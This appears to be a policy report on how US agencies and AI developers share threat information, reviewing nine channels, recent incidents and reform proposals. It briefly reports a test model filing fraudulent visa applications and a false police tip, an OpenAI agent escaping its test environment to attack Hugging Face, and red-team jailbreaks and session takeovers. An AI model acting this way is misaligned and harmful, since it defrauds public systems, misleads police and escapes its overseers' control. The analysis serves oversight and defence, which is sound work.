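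Between the start of the investigation and the first demands, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department hadn't processed any of the applications. Philadelphia's police said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

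The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that includes the commission's chair, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It announced that all AI companies must report incidents involving their models immediately and repair the damage, and said this was "not optional".

This is the closest real case to the hypothetical calculation. A company came forward, and officials publicly accused it of fraud. Five days later, a commission whose chair had helped lead that response demanded the company's records. Another developer could easily conclude that the company should have kept quiet.

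But the sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic was punished for reporting. The commission's investigation had begun before the company contacted the State Department. Officials also had good reason to be angry, since the incidents concerned the government's own systems and Anthropic had found them in late September. The commission could demand Anthropic's internal documents whether or not the company had volunteered anything. If Anthropic had hidden the visa applications and the commission had found them in those documents, the consequences would probably have been worse.

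The companies and the commission disagree about what the investigation is for. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and its chair has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. In its prospectus, the company also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

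The effect on sharing depends on the kind of information. Anthropic already knew about the investigation when it reported the visa applications, so the threat of a regulator didn't stop it from sharing them. The new reporting rule should also produce more reports of models misbehaving, because it makes not reporting riskier. But the White House didn't specify penalties, and its statement didn't define an "incident", so a developer can't tell whether it has to report a foreign spy who misuses its model or only a model that acts on its own.

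Sharing may reduce candour inside the companies more than it reduces formal reporting. An engineer who knows that regulators may read her notes could write less down, or ask a lawyer to edit them first. Her employer might then understand less about what went wrong, even if its reports are complete.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

VandeHei reports that in the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Any code-breaking agency would want to know this, and all sides kept it secret for months.

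The New York Times then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and it is unclear whether every company agreed to pause.

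Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their side in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They didn't mention a pause, but they seemed to object politely to one by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

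The NSA replied on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to Lotz. It said it was working with the companies so they could develop their technology securely and at full speed. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency didn't say whether it had asked for a pause. All three accounts could be true, because an agency can ask two companies to stop one line of research and still believe that it isn't slowing technology in general.

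In this case information was shared, and it led to action. On 2 December the government publicly urged organisations to switch to newer encryption that resists these attacks. VandeHei reports that the companies welcomed the warning, which came sooner than they had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Cooperation was easier here than it would be for most threats. The weaknesses were in mathematics that other people had designed, so the discovery brought the companies prestige instead of embarrassment. They didn't have to hand over customer data. Because they depend on the same encryption as everyone else, a report was also worth far more to them than the $0.2 million in the example.

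A research team that expects a request to stop work may finish the work before telling the government, even if the request would be polite and carry no penalty. That delay would be bad for the NSA, which gained months of preparation because the companies came to it early.

The episode also shows why outsiders find an agency's motives hard to judge. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a weakness that few people know about. It learned of the companies' progress months before it warned the public, and the warning didn't name the affected algorithms. It might have acted this way because it hoped to exploit the weaknesses, or because it needed time to write instructions for thousands of organisations without telling hackers where to look. The urgent public advice to change encryption fits the second explanation better, because every organisation that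 follows it also becomes harder for the NSA to spy on.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA issued two statements about the discoveries on the same day. The one it issued alone called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the one it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption would have had to choose which statement to believe, without access to the findings behind either.

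## What the existing channels carry

American officials and companies have built or promised at least nine channels that could carry information about AI threats. Most date from 2024 or later, and outsiders know little about how several of them work. In this table, "unclassified" includes information that the participants agree to keep confidential.

| Channel | Who takes part | Direction | Secrecy | Threats | Legal protection | Known results |
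|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Six AI companies | Between companies | Unclassified | Flaws in models, attacks on them, dangerous abilities | 2015 Act, for cyber threats only | Members are sharing information |
| CAISI testing agreements (from August 2024) | CAISI and individual developers | Both ways | Mostly unclassified | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Terms of each agreement | OpenAI fixed flaws that testers found |
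| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (2021) | CISA, other agencies, technology companies | Both ways | Mostly unclassified | Cyberattacks | 2015 Act | Two AI exercises and a playbook |
| AI-ISAC (promised July 2025) | AI companies, infrastructure operators, agencies | Both ways, if it opens | Undecided | Cyber threats involving AI | Probably the 2015 Act | A draft memo by February 2026 |
| Early access to models (June 2026 order) | NSA, other agencies, willing developers | Models go in, some assessments come back | Classified tests | Hacking ability | Confidentiality terms, details secret | Framework complete in August 2026, use unconfirmed |
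| Gold Eagle (July 2026) | Treasury, CISA, Pentagon, software makers, other companies | Both ways | Unclassified | Software flaws | Probably the 2015 Act | Receiving reports |
| Section 4(c) partnerships (June 2026 memorandum) | NSA, other agencies, willing companies | Mainly to companies | Unknown | Theft of models, distillation | None specific | No public list of partners |
| White House task force (October 2026) | Senior officials, who consult companies | Mainly to government | Unknown | Cyber, biology, control of models | None yet | A charter and a demand for incident reports |
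| State incident reports (from January 2026) | Large developers, state offices | To government | Unclassified | Catastrophic harm, loss of control | Exemption from public-records law | First public summaries due from 2027 |

### Developers warning one another

The Frontier Model Forum's channel is the only one in the table that the industry runs. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members may exchange jailbreaks, attempts to corrupt training data, cyber threat indicators, and evidence that a model could help with weapons or operate on its own. The companies produce this information themselves, so an engineer without a security clearance can normally use a warning the day it arrives.

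The forum's mandate includes sharing with government and civil society, but only the member companies signed the agreement. An agency learns what they exchange only if someone passes it on. Elon Musk's xAI isn't among the members listed earlier, so a hacker banned from Claude could move to Grok without xAI receiving the forum's warning. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the propaganda network in Kenya shows that rivals do warn each other, though the tip may not have gone through the forum.

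### Tests by the Commerce Department

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their major models before and after release. A year later, OpenAI said CAISI's testers had combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, to take over the session the agent was working in. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

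A repair that fast was possible because the testers could explain exactly what they had done. CAISI also works with the NSA and the Energy Department on national security risks, where such an explanation may be secret.

The agreements cover models, so they are little help when the threat is a user. CAISI doesn't hold records of what individual users typed, and it isn't the body a developer would ask to identify a suspected spy.

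### CISA's collaborative and the unfinished AI centre

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 so that agencies and companies could plan defences together and exchange information about attacks. In 2024 it ran two exercises in which officials and AI companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system. CISA included the lessons in its January 2025 playbook. The collaborative deals with cyberattacks, so a developer would have to report a worrying finding about biological viruses elsewhere.

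The White House promised a more specialised channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Firms in a sector use an ISAC to exchange threat information, and banks, hospitals and water companies already have them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology instead of a sector, because the government thinks AI threats affect every sector. Companies could use it to compare attacks and brief officials, who could then alert hospitals or power stations.

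In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the centre was still circulating within the government and that he had no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he attributed the delay to officials not wanting to duplicate what companies had already built and still deciding how far government or industry should lead. Both concerns are sensible, since the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was almost a year old by then, but the plan had produced no working centre in about six months. President Trump's June order then created a clearinghouse for software flaws without mentioning the AI-ISAC, and it is unclear whether the memo has advanced since.

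CISA was also replacing the framework under which officials and infrastructure companies had met since 2006. Andersen said the old framework never focused on cybersecurity, and that the new one would allow groups on particular topics and include companies that previously had no clear place. That could suit AI developers, which don't fit easily into sectors designed for industries such as pipelines and banking.

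Some experts doubt that AI needs many new arrangements. In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said that AI phishing may turn out to be "still phishing", in which case existing channels could handle much of the work. He also thought AI might change attacks in ways nobody yet understands. His argument applies to hackers using AI, but hardly to a model that gives good advice on toxins, because no cybersecurity channel covers that risk.

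### Early access to new models

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its new model is unusually good at hacking. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests and after consulting other officials. If the director finds that it is, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer can choose those partners together, so that companies running important infrastructure get time to prepare.

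This channel is the closest in the table to a classified exchange. The developer supplies a model, and the government shares its assessments "as appropriate". Suppose the tests show that a model can break into a particular military radio. The developer needs to know how the model did it to train the model to refuse. The NSA may want to keep the radio's weakness secret, so it might tell the developer only that the model passed the threshold. That could justify a delay, but the developer wouldn't know what to fix.

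The order requires protection for the developer's secrets and rules out compulsory licensing. But it creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that wanted to sue over a leak would probably need a separate contract.

Outsiders can't check what protection the companies received. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished in September. Lawmakers had by then attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). There is a case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew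 the questions could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the rules on confidentiality and the use of submitted models should be secret too.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was having many conversations with leading developers. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he didn't say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which careful spies may prefer.

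Defense One also relays New York Times reporting that the NSA has used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency that judges how dangerous a model is may therefore also want to use it for spying. A developer might accept both uses, but would reasonably want to know which one it was agreeing to.

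### Gold Eagle

The June order also required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage.

A company that uses AI to find software flaws can report them through VINCE, an online platform from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real, removes duplicates and helps CISA decide which to deal with first. The software's maker then gets the report and can write a fix. If ten companies scan the same free software library with similar models, the volunteers who maintain it should get one report instead of ten. A White House official told reporters at the launch that the government also plans to use commercial models, including Mythos, to search for flaws.

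Gold Eagle could help in the water-plant example if the pump controller has a flaw that a model can find. The manufacturer might fix the flaw before the man tried to use it. Nobody would learn who he was, but he could do less damage.

The White House promised that Gold Eagle would receive and repair flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought such promises overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. This may be its most valuable job, because a model can find flaws much faster than a small software company can fix them, and just passing on more reports would leave the company further behind.

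A more serious criticism is that the government has given little detail about how it would protect a company that reports a flaw. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, made this point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, and said companies might hesitate most when no fix existed yet. He wants changes that would shield companies that report voluntarily from other legal consequences. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that the launch left open how companies would join and how the government would keep their reports safe. It also warns banks that regulators may later mention Gold Eagle in their guidance, so examiners could come to expect banks to use it even though it is voluntary.

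The 2015 Act should protect many of these reports, because its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes security flaws. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies to check whether the protection fully covers their plans and to look for contract terms that fill any gap. Protection from lawsuits depends on using the Act's approved route to Homeland Security, so one question is whether a report through VINCE counts as using that route. Such advice goes out of date quickly because the Act's extensions are short.

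Companies may also worry about who sees an unrepaired flaw. The order gives the NSA's director a role in forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA uses some flaws to collect intelligence. The White House's announcement doesn't explain how officials would keep the clearinghouse's work separate from intelligence collection.

CISA has told critics that Gold Eagle adds to existing private and community efforts without replacing them. It says companies should still use VINCE for traditional reports and the usual incident channels for attacks in progress. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, told a security conference in August that the growing number of flaws called for "ruthless prioritization". These answers address duplication and overload, but they don't address Barney's question about what happens to a company whose report reveals its own mistake.

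### The partnerships due by 3 October

Section 4(c) of the national security memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June addresses the protection of AI companies directly. The White House gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The deadline was 3 October 2026. The partnerships "may include":

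- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies couldn't do alone
- better protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The list is optional, so an agency could meet the requirement by helping to guard a data centre without sharing any intelligence. The most concrete item is the support for defence contractors, because the NSA already offers them free services such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning their networks for weaknesses. These services would help a developer keep hackers away from its models, but wouldn't help it identify spies among its paying customers.

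No agency appears to have named its partners or announced that it met the deadline. The agencies published their advisory on distillation in September, and the CIA is reportedly briefing developers, but neither has a confirmed link to section 4(c). The NSA's 8 December statement about its work with AI companies, as Lotz reports it, doesn't mention the memorandum.

The NSA was also working with AI companies before the memorandum. It created its AI Security Center in September 2023, partly to build partnerships with industry. A year later The Washington Times reported that the agency's wider collaboration centre had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with important AI companies. The December statement could therefore describe new arrangements, old ones or both.

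Some of the work may be deliberately secret. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and a company might not want foreign spies to know what help it was getting. But secrecy makes it hard for a smaller developer to find out whether it can join. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes the partnerships as open to "willing private-sector companies" but gives no instructions for applying.

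AI companies that already sell to the military are probably the best placed to receive classified warnings. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. That work requires staff with security clearances, who could also read a classified warning about an attack on their employer.

AI firms that now cooperate with the NSA voluntarily may soon have less choice. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the NSA was considering requiring that it see any significant AI code-breaking discovery first. It was also considering security clearances for people doing the most sensitive work of that kind. Such rules would guarantee the agency information but wouldn't oblige it to share anything in return.

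### The White House task force

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that later ordered companies to report incidents. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Six AI companies had already accepted commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight in a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

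The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, which should end in February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Biology is a welcome subject because most of the other channels are about computers.

At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for how developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) explains why reporting had become urgent. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform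 for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies later admitted to similar escapes, often weeks or months late, and outside researchers had discovered some of the escapes first.

The main criticism of the project is CISA's absence. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in it. Experts later warned that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). CISA knows those operators, and the 2015 Act protects many reports only if they go through its parent department. A group that collects reports some other way would have to build new relationships and might leave companies with weaker protection.

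The government has publicly defended the task force's purpose more than its membership. President Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. A few days earlier, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had argued for closer collaboration with industry and against too much regulation, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). CISA keeps its part in Gold Eagle, so the administration hasn't removed it from AI security altogether. None of this explains who will handle a water company's calls if the task force asks the company to report an attack.

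The Director of National Intelligence, who co-leads the task force, can ask the agencies for secret information that developers need, which CISA cannot easily do. But the other co-leader's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company would also be telling its investigator whatever it told the task force.

### Incident reports to the states

California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They normally have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. New York's similar law, with a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

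These laws require developers to report very little espionage. California's definition of a reportable incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model that escapes control or deceives its developer in dangerous ways. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If Chinese hackers stole a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. Nor would Anthropic have had to report the 2025 campaign in which hackers used Claude to steal data.

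A state emergency office also has few ways to check a report against foreign intelligence. It can pass the report to federal agencies, but that adds a step to a process that may already have taken 15 days. State reports are more useful for showing how often models misbehave.

### Whether legal protection is enough

Several of the proposals so far assume that companies would share more if the law protected them. The government has already tried legal protection for sharing information about ordinary cyber threats. In 2016 Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes threat indicators between computers automatically, and the 2015 Act protects companies that use it.

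A 2020 audit of the service by the department's inspector general found that the number of participants had grown to about 250 by the end of 2018, but only a handful were sending indicators to CISA, while the rest only received them. Participants also complained about quality. A typical entry might give a network address without explaining what an attacker had done with it, so a security team couldn't tell whether to block it. The inspector general's 2022 audit again found that many indicators lacked enough context to act on.

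According to the 2024 audit, the number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that produced good information. The number later recovered, largely because of a small group of contributors, but the inspector general reported in 2025 that CISA hadn't settled its plans for the service's future.

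The Act's protection stayed the same throughout the decline, so a change in the law can't explain it. Staffing, technology and the decisions of a few large contributors mattered more. The audits are strong evidence that a safe harbour alone won't produce useful exchange, although even fewer companies might have taken part without the Act's protection.

The audits also suggest that volume is a poor measure of success. A service could double its indicator count by accepting a feed of old addresses that every security company already blocks. By contrast, Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from a single list of warning signs that NNSA experts had written for that purpose. An AI-ISAC that offered only a protected mailbox would probably turn out like Automated Indicator Sharing.

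### How Britain does it

Britain puts more of this work in one place. Its AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and works closely with the intelligence and defence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025, when it also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

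The institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. Its cleared staff can in principle read a secret assessment of what a weapons programme needs, test whether a model could help with it, and then discuss the model's behaviour with the developer at a lower level of classification. Because the institute isn't a regulator, a developer has less to fear from revealing a weakness to it than to a body led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

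Some of the results are public. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Finding them was getting harder, though. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

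British law also makes it simpler to give information to an intelligence agency. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to the intelligence services to help them do their work, and doing so doesn't breach a duty of confidence. Data protection law still applies. The United States has no equally general permission.

The British arrangement has limits that the US government doesn't face. Most of the developers are American, and the institute can't force them to hand over a model. These developers also have to follow the American rules, described earlier, on exporting technical information and disclosing users' prompts, and the 2015 Act doesn't protect what they send to London.

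The public results, like CAISI's, concern models. They are good evidence that one institute can connect developers with people who know secrets, but they don't show that it helps either side identify a spy. Britain may do that through GCHQ or MI5 without disclosing it.

The United States could copy the British structure, but it would have to combine jobs that now belong to different bodies. CAISI has the expertise to test models, the NSA has the classified information, and Homeland Security runs the channel that gives companies legal protection, so a developer with one problem may need all three.

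### Names still lack a channel

The existing channels serve the five kinds of information described at the beginning unevenly. Indicators can travel both ways through CISA, and an unclassified channel is often good enough for them because an address can be useful without its context. The NSA's early-access scheme and CAISI's tests cover findings about what models can do, although biology still lacks anything like the NNSA project. Software flaws go through Gold Eagle, and companies can take the most sensitive ones straight to the NSA, as the private talks about encryption show. Section 4(c) provides for a secret exchange about attempts to steal models or recruit staff, but nobody outside can confirm that it works.

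No known classified channel lets AI developers and intelligence agencies exchange the identities of threat actors in both directions. A developer can send the FBI a name when the law allows, and the CIA can tell an executive which foreign service is interested in her company. But no public American arrangement lets cleared people from both sides compare the names they hold, ask whether two names belong to the same person, and send the answer back. The water-plant case requires this kind of exchange, which none of the nine channels provides.

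## Proposals for a better channel and how to judge them

Policy researchers have tried to fill several gaps, including the missing channel for names. Some developers want change too. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told lawmakers that industry needs "good and quick and sensitive channels" to the government and between companies for new information about AI threats. Policy researchers disagree about most of the design, including whether it requires a new organisation.

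### From a coordinator to a fusion centre

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed reporting dangerous AI capabilities in a way adapted from how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", usually a developer, would tell a government coordinator that a model can do something dangerous. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", which are working groups of agencies and companies, with each group handling one kind of risk. This would give the defenders time to prepare before the public finds out. Later that year Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, proposed a government intermediary that would work inside the leading companies while protecting their intellectual property. They expected some of the work to need classified data.

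Hersman goes further and proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, which would combine reports from agencies and companies. Its staff would hold security clearances and work in secure buildings on classified computers. They would exchange information every day, test models, judge which findings are too dangerous to publish, and send warnings in a crisis. Companies and agencies would govern the centre together.

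*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that existing agencies handle the information sharing. ODNI would become the federal "fusion point" and collect secret intelligence, while CAISI would gather what the companies know. A National AI Reserve Corps of vetted experts would help in emergencies.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, proposes putting CAISI in charge of AI risks across the government. CSET prefers what it calls light-touch measures, with the Frontier Model Forum as a point of contact for the agencies. Mitch and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, describe several options. The mildest would let companies regulate themselves but give them one federal liaison and better intelligence. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*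 argues that the government doesn't need a new body. IT-ISAC is the existing exchange for information technology firms, so it is also defending its own role.

| Proposal | Host | Reporting | Main threats at the start | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Undecided | Voluntary | Biology | Safe harbours for good-faith sharing, including from export controls |
| Federal fusion point | ODNI, with CAISI | Voluntary | Mostly cyber | None proposed |
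| CAISI as lead agency | CAISI | Voluntary, with a mandate in reserve | Cyber, biology, loss of control | A renewed 2015 Act, perhaps more |
| Self-regulation with a liaison | One agency, perhaps CISA or the NSA | Voluntary | Theft of models | A clearer 2015 Act |
| Light-touch measures | Existing bodies | Mostly voluntary | Cyber, chemistry, biology | For whistleblowers and outside researchers |
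| Coordinated disclosure | One of several agencies | Required, if Congress agrees | Any dangerous ability | Modelled on the 2015 Act |
| Existing ISACs | IT-ISAC and others | Voluntary | Cyber | The 2015 Act |

### Who should host it

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) can request information from every intelligence agency, and it already has secure rooms and networks. Rosen and Covino want it to send warnings to industry at several classification levels. But ODNI has little experience of how commercial models work, and a developer's foreign customers may dislike the developer having an intelligence office as its main contact.

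CAISI has the opposite strengths. Its staff understand the models, and it isn't a regulator. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for it to become the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, with access to classified computers and security agencies' data. OpenAI has an interest in this choice, since under its plan CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. CAISI is also small, and received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 financial year, according to Egan and colleagues, who would give it $59.2 million a year. Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million. Even with more money, CAISI would still need a permanent leader and a supply of secret intelligence.

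RAND researchers found that the number of agency contact points confuses companies, which is a good argument for a single liaison. They think CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than CAISI. CISA belongs to the department that receives protected reports under the 2015 Act, but it has lost staff, and Geller found no role for it in the White House task force.

Dividing the work between ODNI and CAISI looks best on balance, because a developer could talk to CAISI staff who understand its models while ODNI searched classified files. However, a report to CAISI wouldn't automatically get the legal protection that the 2015 Act gives to reports sent through Homeland Security.

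An industry-run exchange avoids much of the clearance problem. Supporters usually cite the financial sector's ISAC, founded in 1999, which lets banks warn one another. But the ISAC couldn't make agencies release information that banks could use. When GAO reviewed cybersecurity in banking in 2015, representatives of more than 50 financial institutions said they had trouble getting adequate threat information from federal sources.

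Hersman suggests the National Counterterrorism Center as a model because it has secure facilities, cleared staff and legal authority to combine intelligence from different agencies. Congress wrote the center into law in 2004, after the government had failed to put together what it knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the center's first big public test went badly.

On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and agencies had separate intelligence about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. In 2010 the Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 points of failure. It concluded that the National Counterterrorism Center wasn't adequately organized for its job and that no agency saw itself as responsible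 for tracking every terrorist threat. A White House review found that the State Department at first believed Abdulmutallab had no valid visa because someone had misspelled his name.

The government already had the fragments of information, and many of the analysts had clearances. A new AI centre could fail in the same way if it collected reports without assigning a particular analyst to follow up weak matches. It would also need software that can connect two spellings of the same name. These details probably matter more than which agency runs the centre.

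### Voluntary or required reports

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to require developers to report dangerous abilities. They expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and thought an office of 15 people could handle them for about $8 million. Even with 1,000 reports, each person would handle only about 67 a year.

Reports about suspicious users would quickly overwhelm an office of that size. In the earlier invented example, one developer with a billion users sent 1,720 names after two rounds of review. Five such developers would send 8,600, or more than 570 for each of the 15 staff. Each person would receive about two and a half names every working day, and a single espionage case can take weeks to investigate.

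Required reporting can also lower the quality of reports. O'Brien and colleagues point to the CyberTipline, the system through which American internet companies must report child sexual abuse material. It received about 36 million reports in 2023. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that the police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many companies left out important details. They estimated that roughly 5 to 8% of reports led to an arrest. A company that fears punishment for missing a case has reason to report everything, especially if the law defines the duty vaguely. If it isn't sure that the legal protection covers a report, it may send nothing.

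Voluntary systems have the opposite weakness, since companies can stop cooperating when it becomes uncomfortable. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and company experts, began investigating major cyberattacks in 2022. After Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. The board's April 2024 report blamed the break-in on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. According to Egan and colleagues, companies became reluctant to share information during the board's next inquiry, into Chinese intrusions at telephone companies, and the board had no power to demand it. The board had completed three investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

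Egan and colleagues propose a similar board for AI incidents, with full-time members, subpoena power, and liability protection for companies that cooperate. Such a board makes sense after a disaster, but it shouldn't also receive early warnings, because few companies will confide in an organisation that may later publish a report blaming them.

For ordinary sharing, the CNAS researchers propose keeping reports voluntary while officials prepare a mandate in case companies stop cooperating. One possible basis for the mandate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, and President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. The Act lapsed that September, so officials can't assume it will be available when they need it.

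The case for requiring developers to report is strongest for findings about what models can do. These findings are few, come from a handful of companies, and needn't include any user's data. Reports about users should stay voluntary, partly because a duty to search for suspects would make it easier for a court to treat the developer as the government's agent.

### Which threats to start with

Hersman would start with biology because it has no ready-made channel. But real misuse is so rare that a centre devoted to it might go months without a live report, and its staff would have little practice when one arrived.

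Cyberattacks would give a new channel plenty of practice, but several organisations already deal with them. IT-ISAC argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. It also says the government could already share its intelligence on AI threats with existing ISACs. These arguments, and a similar one from Michael Daniel, apply to hacking but not to toxins.

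A sensible compromise would be to start with biology and add state-backed espionage, where both sides have regular cases and the agencies know things that developers can't find out. Hersman also proposes exercises in which officials and companies rehearse a crisis. These could reveal simple problems, such as a secure phone that nobody answers at weekends.

The centre would also have to decide what kind of information to send. The RAND researchers distinguish long-term assessments, descriptions of a particular campaign, and technical details for immediate use. One industry expert told them the government shares too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to protect. Mitch and colleagues would therefore begin by asking developers what they need, although some developers may request intelligence that helps them compete.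 They warn that a security team can miss an important message if it receives more information than it can read.

### Whether to include names

Hersman's plan would keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. The coordinator in the 2024 proposal would mostly receive reports about models, so it would need users' names even less. The RAND researchers include network addresses and other technical traces among the information companies and the government might exchange.

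These limits protect users, but they leave the water-plant case unsolved. Each developer could list its customers who asked about the pump controller or wrote to water contractors, but nobody can see that one address appears on both lists and on the agency's.

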